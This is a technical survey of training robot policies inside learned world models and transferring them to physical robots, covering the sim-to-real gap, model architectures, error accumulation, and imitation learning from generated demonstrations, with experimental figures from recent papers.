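# Training Robots in World Models and Transferring Them to the Real World

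## Policies, simulators and learned world models

In robotics, a world model is a learned system that predicts what a robot will observe after it takes an action. Engineers train it on recordings of robots at work, usually video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The robot's control program, called the policy, maps what the robot observes, and sometimes a written instruction, to the robot's next action. The policy can practise against the world model's predictions instead of on hardware. This takes computing time, but it breaks nothing and many copies can run at once. Some of the model's predictions are wrong, however, so a policy that works in the model may not work on a real robot.

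### One task, from camera to success rate

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used four test tasks on a physical robot. In one, a small robot arm at a sink is instructed to "put the eggplant into the yellow basket". The set-up comes from *BridgeData V2* (2023), a collection of robot recordings, which describes a WidowX 250 arm with several cameras and images of 640 by 480 pixels. The arm receives five commands per second, and the whole set-up costs about 4,000 dollars.

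Five times a second, the policy receives an observation, here the latest camera image, and returns an action. The action specifies a small shift and turn of the gripper and whether to open or close it. The arm moves, possibly moving the eggplant, and the camera captures the next image. A rollout is one full attempt, in which this loop repeats from the starting position to the end of the task. A judge (a person, a script or a learned model) then assigns a reward of 1 if the eggplant is in the basket and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the share of rollouts with a reward of 1.

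The starting policy in that experiment was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. After training on human demonstrations alone, it put the eggplant in the basket in 8 percent of its physical trials, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything that matters physically: the arm's joint angles, the eggplant's position, its weight, how slippery it is. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$. A transition model $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ gives the score for the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. A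 discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average over rollouts that end at step $H$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and $\gamma = 1$, $J$ is the probability of success, which the measured success rate estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and one at step 100 about 0.37, so the discount favours policies that finish quickly.

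A real robot never observes the full state $s_t$. A camera image does not show how much the eggplant weighs or whether the closed gripper is holding it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore formulates the problem as partially observable. It adds a sensor model $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ for the observation $o_t$ that each state produces, and the policy has to choose actions using the observations and actions so far.

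A world model, written $\hat{T}$, is a learned substitute for $T$. A reward model, which is a learned model that scores rollouts, can likewise replace $R$. Averaging its scores over rollouts in the world model gives $\hat{J}(\pi)$, an estimate of the true value $J(\pi)$. Training inside a world model raises $\hat{J}$, but the robot's user cares about $J$.

### What practice costs on hardware

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a person who drives the arm through the task by remote control. For each image, the policy learns to output the action the person chose. Collecting the examples takes a great deal of labour. *MemoryVLA* (2025), which trained policies on two well-known collections, reports that one has roughly 60,000 remotely driven rollouts and the other roughly 130,000, which a fleet of robots took 17 months to gather. For its own physical tests it added 50 to 150 demonstrations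 for each ordinary task. The examples also rarely show how to recover from trouble, because a competent operator rarely gets into it. A small error puts the arm somewhere no demonstration covered, the next action there is worse, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the classical worst-case bound. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's own states, its shortfall relative to the expert over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the shortfall.

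Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy attempts the task many times, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the actions in high-reward rollouts become more likely. Unlike imitation, this exposes the policy to its own mistakes, but it requires more attempts than hardware can easily provide. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, put a typical run of an evolutionary method, another form of trial and error, at hundreds of thousands of assessments. At one minute each, 100,000 attempts would occupy a single arm day and night for 69 days. Somebody also has to reset the scene, watch the attempt and record the score, as Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Video World Models*, and failures early in training wear out or damage the equipment. Many attempts also provide little feedback. A policy with an 8 percent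 success rate earns the same uninformative zero in about 92 of every 100 attempts, which is one reason why Sharma and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a policy already trained to a passable level by imitation.

Automating data collection has limited benefits. *Physical AI* cites a study of robots that collect data on their own. In that study, reliable resets and success detection remained major burdens, and for some tasks a few human demonstrations helped more than many autonomous attempts.

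### Two substitutes for the physical world

A physics simulator is a hand-written program that computes motion and contact from equations and renders the scene. It combines three-dimensional shapes, joint axes, masses, friction coefficients, a numerical solver and a camera model. Because the program holds the complete state of the scene, it can output the exact position of any object, restart from any saved moment, and replay that moment with a different action or friction coefficient.

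A simulator's errors come from simplification. Aljalbout and colleagues list many, and contact is among the worst. Real materials deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators typically reduce contact to a few points, simplified friction rules or springs. Most simulators also model the robot's links as perfectly rigid and its motors as instantly responsive. Masses and friction coefficients can be wrong, and real sensor noise is messier than the random jitter programmers usually add. In tight insertion tasks, *Physical AI* notes, a soft contact model can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. An engineer can at least look for the cause of such an error, which is usually a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting.

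A learned world model is trained on data. The one in Sharma and colleagues' experiment is a network of 600 million parameters that learned from a large pooled set of robot recordings. It takes recent images and the next actions and generates the images that should follow. It contains no number for the eggplant's mass that somebody could read off or correct, but its output resembles real camera images, and it can depict cloth, food and other soft things that are hard to model with equations. Unlike an ordinary video generator, such a model responds to the robot's actions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, exclude from the term any system that merely produces plausible footage, because footage that ignores the robot's commands is of little use for control.

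The characteristic error of a learned world model is the hallucination, a predicted event that the action would not have caused. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a case from WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives world models the starting image and action sequence of real rollouts. The physical arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting the fruit. On one dataset in the benchmark, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 model scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object being handled. The likely cause is that most demonstrations succeed, so the training data contains few examples of a gripper closing on nothing. Errors also accumulate because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next.

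Simulators and learned world models differ most in how much work a new scene takes. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing robot policies automatically, simulated its drawer task by building a three-dimensional model with the real drawer's exact dimensions, overlaying the real background and matching the look of the scene. With a world model, Sharma and colleagues needed one starting image and one written instruction for a new training task, and they could add clutter by editing the image. This comparison somewhat understates the work a world model takes, because it leaves out recording the data and training the model, though that work is shared across all scenes. The starting image also has to be close to the training data.

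Simulators and learned world models are also becoming harder to distinguish. Generative models now produce scenes that a conventional physics engine runs, and software agents write simulator scenes from a video of the workplace. A "generated environment" is any environment made by a model rather than by hand, whether a network or a physics engine computes its motion.

### What people use a world model for

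A world model can produce training data by generating videos of a robot doing a task. A second program infers the actions that would explain them, and a policy learns from the videos and actions much as it would from human demonstrations. The world model can also replace the physical world as the environment for reinforcement learning, or be used to test finished policies. *WorldGym* (2025) estimates a policy's value by running it inside a world model many times and averaging the scores from a learned reward function.

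A model that is good enough for one of these uses may be useless for another. When the model generates training data, people can filter out bad videos before any policy learns from them. In trial-and-error learning, the policy keeps changing, and the algorithm pushes it toward whatever the model scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. In testing, the policy stays fixed, but the model has to predict failures correctly. If it showed every missed grasp as a success, every grasping policy would get a perfect score. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore treats testing as a separate capability. Its model has to generate an episode from a chosen starting configuration and predict whether the trained agent would fail there, which required modifying a standard world model.

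A fourth use of world models is planning at run time, in which the robot compares the predicted results of several candidate actions before it acts. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Planning raises its own questions, especially about search and computing speed, and is outside the scope of this report, which covers policies that are trained or tested in a generated environment and then run without it.

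### The gap, and what lies beyond it

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in a simulated or generated environment and how it performs on the physical system:

$$G(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap. They reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, in both their transition and sensor models. A small performance gap does not require a perfect simulator, because a sufficiently tolerant policy may be unaffected by many of the simulator's errors.

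A small gap $G$ does not make a policy good, since a policy that fails every time in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues state the goal of transfer as minimising $G$, but the practical goal is a high $J_{\text{real}}$, and $G$ measures how far to trust the simulated score as a guide to it. Because $G$ is an absolute value, it also doesn't show the direction of the error. Success rates of 90 percent in simulation and 60 percent in reality give the same gap as 30 and 60 percent, but engineers could deploy an overrated policy in the first case and discard a usable one in the second.

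*Physical AI* sorts the causes of failed transfer into four kinds, and the eggplant task can suffer from all of them. The dynamics may differ, so that the eggplant slips out of a grip that would have held in simulation. The observations may differ too, and glare from the sink might cause the policy to choose the wrong action. The training distribution may be too narrow, with no examples of an eggplant lying against the wall. The objective may also be wrong, if the judge counted an eggplant balanced on the rim as a success. The cleanest test of whether these problems matter is zero-shot transfer, which means running the policy on the physical system with no further training there.

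Even a good zero-shot result may come from tests at only one sink on one afternoon. Deployment robustness is how reliably a policy succeeds across the objects, places, lighting and disturbances it meets in use. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company's account of its own simulation business, identifies the gap between a convincing demonstration and reliable operation as a major barrier to using robots at scale. In the notation above, $J_{\text{real}}$ depends on the conditions $c$ of the rollout, and robustness concerns $J_{\text{real}}(\pi; c)</br>$ over the whole range of $c$, including the most difficult conditions. The testing service that Sharma and colleagues used offered four tasks across two set-ups, which is enough to compare training methods but covers far less variety than a household.

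### Where the idea came from

Researchers have complained for at least thirty years that success in simulation does not carry over to real robots. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics bred robot controllers by selection and mutation, and needed simulators because breeding takes so many trials. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested whether careful validation and a proper treatment of noise would let such controllers work on a real robot. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using parameters they had determined by experiment. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* repeats the period's advice to start from measurements of the physical robot, add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, and calibrate the simulator against the real robot. Domain randomization, a modern descendant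 of this use of noise, varies a simulator's settings at random during training.

Learned models have a different origin. According to *Physical AI*, Richard Sutton's Dyna combined acting in the real environment with learning a model of it in 1991, and used the model to generate extra experience for the learner. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside its own learned simulation of a video game, then returned it to the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted in a companion paper that most earlier work had learned a model but still trained in the actual environment. Their actual environment was also software, whereas a world model that replaces a physical arm in training has to predict camera images of contact between real objects.

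## How a learned world model stands in for the physical environment

To replace the camera, the arm and the table, a world model has to return the right image after every action. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that does this for a two-armed robot, in enough detail to follow a prediction from start to finish.

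### One prediction step

In one of their tasks the robot has to pick up a mug and put it on a plate. The run begins with one real camera image, $o_0$. An encoder network compresses the image into a latent, a small grid of numbers that keeps what the system needs to redraw the scene. The policy receives the same image and returns an action. A dynamics network takes the recent latents and actions and predicts the next latent. A decoder network turns that latent into an image, and the policy receives it as if a camera had taken it. The policy's next action starts the cycle again:

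$$z_0 = E(o_0), \qquad \hat{z}_t = F(\hat{z}_{t-N:t-1},\, a_{t-N:t-1}), \qquad \hat{o}_t = D(\hat{z}_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(\hat{o}_t)$$

$E$ is the encoder, $F$ is the dynamics network, and $D$ is the decoder. $N$ is the number of past steps that $F$ can use. Hats mark predictions, and everything after $o_0$ is predicted. Each new latent goes directly back into $F$, so only the policy and whoever scores the rollout use the decoded image.

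A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, most of which describe a table and a background that the action doesn't change. Predicting latents instead of pixels takes much less computation. Wang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce single images. They then froze both and trained the dynamics network on sequences of latents, so its targets didn't change during training.

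The dynamics network is a consistency model, a faster relative of the diffusion models behind most video generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, each of which takes a full pass through the network. A consistency model learns to cover the same distance in a few passes. During training, Wang and colleagues added the same noise to a recorded latent at two strengths, $\sigma_{\text{high}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{low}}$. The network had to turn the noisier version into the cleaner one, given the past latents and the actions $a$:

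$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w(\sigma_{\text{high}})\, \left\lVert F(Z_{\sigma_{\text{high}}};\, \sigma_{\text{high}}, \sigma_{\text{low}}, a) - Z_{\sigma_{\text{low}}} \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

$Z$ is the sequence of latents, only the last of which carries the full noise, and $w$ balances the noise levels. Starting from random noise also lets the model represent chance. The same push might tip a mug to the left or to the right, and a consistency model can generate either outcome from different noise, whereas a network that had to give one answer would tend to blur the two together.

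Two further choices sustain long rollouts. First, the system drops the oldest latent from the context window as it adds the newest, so the thousandth frame takes no more computation than the hundredth. The drawback is that an object hidden for longer than the window leaves no trace in the input. Second, Wang and colleagues added a little noise to the past latents during training. This trains the network to tolerate errors in its own predictions, which serve as the past latents during a rollout.

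### Data, speed and prediction scores

For each physical task, Wang and colleagues recorded about 600 episodes of play, in which an operator moved the arms and objects around without having to complete the task. This took one person about six hours. Each episode has 200 steps at ten steps per second, so the recordings contain about three hours and twenty minutes of motion. Some movements were restricted. When the robot pushes a T-shaped block, for example, the grippers move only in a plane. Training took about 18 hours on one data-centre GPU, and the mug model occupies 176 megabytes.

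The finished model generates 15 frames per second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That is fast enough for a person to steer the simulated arms and record demonstrations for imitation learning, which has been the model's main use so far.

Wang and colleagues tested several models' predictions by giving them the same starting images and recorded actions from seven tasks, one of them in a physics simulator. Each model predicted 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds, without receiving another real image. The baselines were Cosmos, NVIDIA's large video model, fine-tuned on the same data; Dreamer 4, a world model designed for training agents; DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pretrained vision network; and UVA, which generates video and actions together. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, LPIPS measures how much two images differ in a vision network's features, and FVD compares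 the statistics of whole clips, including their motion.

| Model | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive World Simulator | 25.82 | 0.051 | 243 |
| Dreamer 4 | 20.81 | 0.163 | 1,747 |
| Cosmos | 18.91 | 0.224 | 799 |
| UVA | 17.87 | 0.272 | 2,213 |
| DINO-WM | 17.79 | 0.270 | 1,753 |

The top model's PSNR is five points higher than Dreamer 4's, which means its squared pixel error is roughly a third as large. The ranking below first place depends on the measure. Cosmos has a lower PSNR than Dreamer 4 but does better on FVD, with a score less than half of Dreamer 4's. Wang and colleagues ran the competing models mostly at default settings and used a community reimplementation of Dreamer 4, so the margins may partly reflect differences in tuning.

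### Why errors accumulate

Errors in each prediction carry over into the next, and the usual training method, teacher forcing, makes this worse. It gives the network the true recorded past at every step, so the network never learns to predict from a past that contains small errors. *Sword* (2026) describes how this mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, appears once the model runs on its own output. An imitation policy drifts away from its demonstrations for much the same reason.

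Small prediction errors matter more during contact. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters while the gripper moves through the air, but it can determine whether the gripper picks up a mug when it closes. If the model predicts the wrong outcome, the policy responds to the wrong image with an action it would not have taken in reality, and the rollout moves further from what would have happened.

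In a compact model of a walking robot, the training method affected how quickly prediction errors grew. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, replaced teacher forcing with training on the model's own predictions over eight consecutive steps. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the model and trained it both ways on ten short recordings of simulated walking, holding out each recording in turn. The teacher-forced version had about 10 percent less error than the other version one step ahead, but twice as much after 100 steps, or two seconds, and five times as much after 368 steps. From step 29 onward, the teacher-forced version was less accurate than a forecast that nothing would change.

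Singh also started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states and measured how quickly those states diverged. In models trained to predict one step ahead, the gap grew at 0.61 per second, which more than triples it in two seconds. In models trained on eight of their own predicted steps, it shrank at 0.43 per second. A model can still be inaccurate when the gap doesn't grow. Of 17 models that did worse at 100 steps than the no-change forecast, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below.

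*Sword* warns that when a world model is trained on its own output, errors can build up during the rollouts and make training unstable. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, with rewards computed on the world model's own rollouts. Better memory also helps. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) reduced LPIPS after 64 frames from 0.159 to 0.106 on one dataset and from 0.233 to 0.204 on another by choosing which past frames to keep. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that the known remedies help but that none eliminates the problem.

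### Large video models fine-tuned on robot data

The Interactive World Simulator needs new play data for every task. One alternative is to add robot actions to a large video generator, which has already learned how scenes look and move from large amounts of footage.

In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter video generator that accepted no robot actions and fine-tuned it on DROID, a public collection of 95,599 robot rollouts from 564 scenes, about 19,000 of them failures. The model receives the next second of actions as 15 arm poses and matches each generated frame to its own pose. Without this matching, PSNR for the wrist camera fell from 19.18 to 15.69. The model also receives seven earlier frames, spaced one to two seconds apart and labelled with the arm's pose, so it can look up what the camera recorded when the arm was last in a similar position. Removing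 these frames lowered PSNR by only 0.34 points over the ten-second test. Because the training data was broad, the model produced usable predictions in a new laboratory and from new camera positions. It still predicted collisions and sliding objects poorly.

Even DROID covers few of the things people do with their hands. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) therefore pretrains a video model on 44,711 hours of first-person human video. This video contains no robot commands, so *DreamDojo* also trains a separate network to supply a substitute. The network takes two consecutive frames and compresses the change between them into 32 numbers. A decoder must then reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and these numbers. Because 32 numbers cannot hold a whole image, they mostly encode the motion. The world model learns from human video with these numbers in place of actions. *DreamDojo*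 then replaces the model's action input and fine-tunes the whole network on recordings of the target robot.

The human video helped modestly. On a humanoid robot handling unfamiliar objects, it raised PSNR from 20.58 to 21.02. Volunteers preferred the physics of the smaller DreamDojo model in 62.5 percent of comparisons with its base model, which had not been trained on human video. How actions entered the network mattered at least as much. Sending each group of four actions only to the frames it affected raised PSNR by 1.3 points on a test of actions absent from ordinary robot data, such as reaching for an object and missing it. The human video added 0.4 points on the same test.

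### Models in explicit 3D

A video model generates each camera view without an underlying 3D scene, so two views of the same mug can be inconsistent. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents the 3D World Simulator, which predicts the scene itself. Five stereo cameras supply a cloud of coloured points, and touch sensors on the fingertips supply readings as points in the same space. An encoder summarises the cloud in a coarse 3D grid covering a workspace of 52 by 32 by 28 centimetres, and the dynamics network predicts the next grid. Unlike a loose cloud of points, the grid gives the network fixed locations to predict. A decoder expands the occupied cells into many small coloured blobs (3D Gaussians), which ordinary rendering can show from any viewpoint.

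The dynamics network predicts each step in a single pass, without diffusion, so it produces one future for a given history and action. During training, it predicts several steps in a row from a noisy history. It uses about two hours of data per task and runs at 50 steps per second on an RTX 5090. Over 200 steps on six tasks, it reached a PSNR of 23.24, compared with 20.59 for the best video model tested, and reduced the relative depth error from 14.7 to 9.7 percent.

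That comparison also included the Interactive World Simulator, adapted to predict depth and several views. It scored 12.59, well behind Cosmos at 18.51, although it had easily outperformed Cosmos in its own paper. The simulator's small network was built for a single view and probably performed poorly with the extra outputs. Careless treatment of a rival model is an unlikely explanation, because the lead author of the earlier paper also co-wrote the later one. A model's prediction score in one configuration is a poor guide to its score in another.

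Policies trained on demonstrations from the 3D World Simulator assembled a plug and socket about as well as policies trained on real demonstrations. Both had touch data, and both did much better than policies trained on real images alone. In the simulator, however, anything outside the workspace has to stay still or follow a simple formula. For objects absent from its training data, the model predicted shapes better than older 3D methods but rendered them less accurately than the best of those methods. On the page for their public demonstration, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn that the cloth "will look strange" if a user moves the arms into positions the training data doesn't cover.

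### Models without images, and the cost of a rollout

A walking robot can often do without a camera. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the model of Li and colleagues predicts 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. Singh counts 1.4 million parameters in the basic version. A model this small is fast enough for reinforcement learning, which here runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, or 409,600 predictions, before each policy update. The Interactive World Simulator would need more than seven hours to generate that many video frames at its usual speed on one graphics card.

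Li and colleagues trained a world model in about 50 minutes, then used it to train a policy in five minutes. The policy transferred zero-shot to the physical robot. Conventional training in a physics simulator took ten minutes in total and gave the same tracking score, so the learned model saved no time on this task. It would have an advantage where no fast and accurate simulator exists. It cannot represent anything outside the robot's own body, such as a mug.

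For tasks that need images, the world model's speed limits how much a policy can practice. At 15 frames per second, a rollout of 192 steps takes 12.8 seconds, so 100,000 rollouts would take one consumer graphics card 15 days. A physical arm moving without a pause would need 22 days. One copy of the model is only slightly faster than the robot, but running many copies at once, with nobody resetting the scene, saves much more time.

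Larger models can be slower than the robot. The full DreamDojo model makes 35 denoising passes per prediction and generates 2.72 frames per second on a data-centre GPU, so the same 100,000 rollouts would take 82 days. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a copy that needs only four passes, using the copy's own earlier output in training. It generates 10.81 frames per second, but its PSNR over a one-minute rollout is 13.15, compared with 14.09 for the full model. With a fixed amount of computing time, engineers can generate fewer, better rollouts, which may be enough for imitation, or more, rougher ones for trial and error.

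### What a training environment needs besides realistic pictures

A world model's video quality is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed little advantage on robot-specific measures. *World-in-World* (2025), which scored models by whether they helped an agent complete its task, found that controllability mattered more than visual quality.

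A world model can improve in prediction accuracy, the usual measure, and still become worse for training policies. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published ANYmal D world model on data from a hand-built physics simulator, then trained policies in them and tested the policies in that simulator. All 18 copies predicted the simulator's physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked. The tests covered only one gait and did not involve hardware.

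A policy in training makes many bad moves, and the world model has to predict their results accurately. Demonstrations lack examples of such moves, so play and failure data supply them. *ProWorld* (2026) compared policies' success rates in a world model with their success rates in the real world. According to its fitted lines, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time in the real world would succeed about 26 percent of the time in the model, or about 19 percent if the model's training data included failures. DreamDojo still does poorly at simulating uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving.

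Rollouts also have to stay correct for the whole task, which in *ProWorld* often lasts more than half a minute. The Interactive World Simulator runs stably for over ten minutes, but its published accuracy scores cover only 19.2 seconds. For the remaining time, stability means only that the images stay coherent, and a mug could still be in the wrong place.

Many current policies use a wrist camera as well as one or two cameras overlooking the table, so the world model has to keep all the views consistent. Predicting the views together can also make the simulated physics more accurate, because the gripper often hides the point of contact from an outside camera. Guo and colleagues report that models with only a single outside view may show an object snapping into the gripper before contact, and that predicting the wrist view as well greatly reduced these hallucinations.

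Finally, a person or a program has to judge whether the rollout succeeded. For Ctrl-World and DreamDojo, people watched the generated videos and judged them, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The videos also biased the results. Ctrl-World tended to underestimate how often policies succeed, and DreamDojo tended to overestimate it. The ANYmal D model automates the decision with a second network that predicts falls. Singh found that this network is trained only on true recorded states, although in use it receives predicted ones. The recordings released with the model also contain no falls.

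## Imitation learning from demonstrations made inside a world model

A world model can supply demonstrations for imitation learning with or without a human operator. An operator can control the imagined robot remotely, much as they would a real one. Without an operator, either a video generator generates a video of the task and a second network infers the actions, or a policy attempts the task inside the model and a judge keeps the successful attempts.

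### Driving the imagined robot

To record a demonstration in the Interactive World Simulator, an operator loads one starting image and steers the simulated robot with a keyboard or a jointed control device. The operator watches the generated images to guide the robot, for example when closing its gripper on a mug. The program saves the images and actions in the same format as a real demonstration, so the policy's training code needs no changes.

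Wang and colleagues tested such demonstrations on four physical tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. A fifth repeated the block pushing in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained four types of policy. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of actions. ACT, the Action Chunking Transformer, also predicts short action sequences. Pi-0 and pi-0.5 are VLAs already trained on large robot datasets.

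Each policy trained on exactly 100 demonstrations of a task. Wang and colleagues varied the generated share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20, and ran ten physical trials for each data point (100 in MuJoCo). The scores give partial credit. In the mug task, for example, the robot earns one point for grasping the mug and another for placing it on the plate. They quote average scores, in percent, for three of the policies:

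| Policy | 100 generated demonstrations | 100 real demonstrations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9 | 90.3 | −2.4 |
| ACT | 76.2 | 73.6 | +2.6 |
| pi-0.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 | −15.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that generated demonstrations are about as good as real ones. The results for Diffusion Policy and ACT support this, since the differences are small and in opposite directions. The results for Pi-0.5 don't fit the conclusion well, because the model lost almost 16 points without real data and its score generally rose as the share of real data increased.

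Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. For eight successes in ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. Averaging over tasks reduces the uncertainty. If each average covers the four physical tasks, it includes 40 trials, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of up to 7 to 10 points. A 10-point loss for Diffusion Policy or ACT could therefore have gone undetected. The pi-0.5 shortfall is a little under two standard errors, which is not conclusive, but the trend across the mixtures makes chance a less likely explanation.

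*RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) later trained the same policy, pi-0.5, only on demonstrations collected through "digital teleoperation", which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *RynnWorld-Teleop*. In this method, the operator's hand movements drive a generated first-person video, and software converts the recorded hand poses into robot commands. The policy succeeded at least some of the time on all four physical tasks, but did worse on each than a policy trained on real demonstrations.

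Generated demonstrations look more useful when added to real ones. In *DreamFAR* (2026), pi-0 had to put three bags of chips into a basket. With 75 real and 75 generated demonstrations, it scored 63 percent, nearly double its score with the 75 real ones alone. But the mixed set was also twice as large, and each policy had only ten trials, so the result doesn't establish how useful a generated demonstration is compared with a real one.

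The best-measured comparison was entirely in software. Wang and colleagues treated MuJoCo as the real environment and trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random motion in it. They then trained ACT and Diffusion Policy on between 5 and 100 demonstrations, either from MuJoCo or from the world model, and tested each policy 100 times. Scores rose with the number of demonstrations at a similar rate for both kinds of data. However, MuJoCo is much easier to model than a laboratory, and 10,000 episodes is far more than the 600 or so that the physical tasks had.

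Recording those 600 episodes took six hours of robot time per task. At a similar pace, 100 real demonstrations would take an hour or two, so the world model saved no robot time in this experiment. It would start to save time once people needed many more demonstrations in the same scene.

In *RoboDream* (2026), an operator moves a real robot arm with no objects present, and a model generates the scene and objects afterwards. Because nobody had to reset anything, 50 recordings took 55 minutes instead of about two hours. The resulting policies succeeded in 32.5 percent of trials on average, compared with 36.3 percent for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations.

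### The same policies in the model and on the robot

A demonstration from a world model is worth copying only if its actions would also work on the robot. To test this agreement, Wang and colleagues compared how policies scored in the model and on the robot. They trained all four types of policy on real data, saved versions during and after training, and ran each version in both settings from the same 20 starting positions per task. On all four physical tasks, policies that scored higher in the model also tended to score higher on the robot. Scores were slightly higher in the model than on the robot for every task except block pushing. The starting positions came from the model's training distribution, so the test covers only scenes similar to those in its training data.

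Slight optimism in a world model does little harm when ranking policies, because it raises most scores together. It may do more harm when collecting demonstrations. If a loose grasp holds in the model, the operator has no reason to tighten it, and the policy learns the loose grasp. Wang and colleagues report that policies trained on generated data alone kept working on the real robot while a person repeatedly disturbed the scene, which is some evidence that the problem is not serious.

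### Recovering actions from generated video

Remote control still takes a person's time for every demonstration. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) replaced the operator with a video generator, which they fine-tuned on recordings of the target robot. Given a starting image and an instruction, such as to pick up a pitcher and water a plant, the generator produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. Such a generator takes no motor commands, but Hou and colleagues count it as a world model because they treat the instruction as a high-level action.

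The video contains no actions for a policy to copy, so an inverse dynamics model has to infer them. This network receives two images taken $H$ steps apart and estimates the actions $\hat{a}$ in between, which *RoboCurate* (2026) writes as

$$\hat{a}_{t:t+H-1} = \mathrm{IDM}(o_t,\, o_{t+H})$$

Jang and colleagues moved this window along the video one frame at a time until every frame had its actions. The video also lacks joint readings, so they set those inputs to zero when training the policy.

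An inverse dynamics model needs a lot of training data to cover the robot's possible actions, and Mei and colleagues warn that it generalises poorly beyond that data. It also can't correct errors in a video. If a mug jumps into a gripper that never touched it, the model still returns actions that match the arm's movement, and a policy trained on them learns to miss the mug. When Jang and colleagues replayed recovered actions in a simulated copy of the robot, they traced most of the problems to the videos rather than the labels. *VeriTouch* (2026) therefore screens generated images and touch readings before it extracts any actions.

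Jang and colleagues first used the generated recordings to supplement a few real demonstrations, usually 8 to 13 per task. They added 300 generated recordings per task on the GR1 humanoid, 100 on a Franka arm, and a few dozen on the low-cost SO-100 arm. The table gives average scores in percent for GR00T N1, NVIDIA's VLA. The last column is for training on all the real demonstrations, 100 per task for the GR1 and Franka and 40 or 50 for the SO-100.

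| Robot | Few real demonstrations | Few real plus generated | All real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 (4 tasks) | 37 | 46 | 69 |
| Franka (3 tasks) | 23 | 37 | 57 |
| SO-100 (2 tasks) | 21 | 46 | 38 |

On the GR1, the generated recordings improved scores a bit under a third as much as the remaining real demonstrations did, and on the Franka about two fifths as much. On the SO-100, the generated recordings helped more than the real demonstrations because of one task, tic-tac-toe, where the scores over ten trials were 65 percent with the generated recordings and 40 percent with the real demonstrations. Generated data also lowered Diffusion Policy's score for hammering with the GR1 from 35 to 15 percent.

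The more surprising results were on tasks nobody had demonstrated. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the video generator on 2,884 recordings of the GR1 picking up and placing objects, then had it generate 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as pouring and ironing. GR00T N1 scored 43.2 percent on these behaviours after training on the generated videos alone, compared with 11.2 percent after training on the pick-and-place recordings. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar places, it scored 28.5 percent with the generated videos and 0 percent with the recordings.

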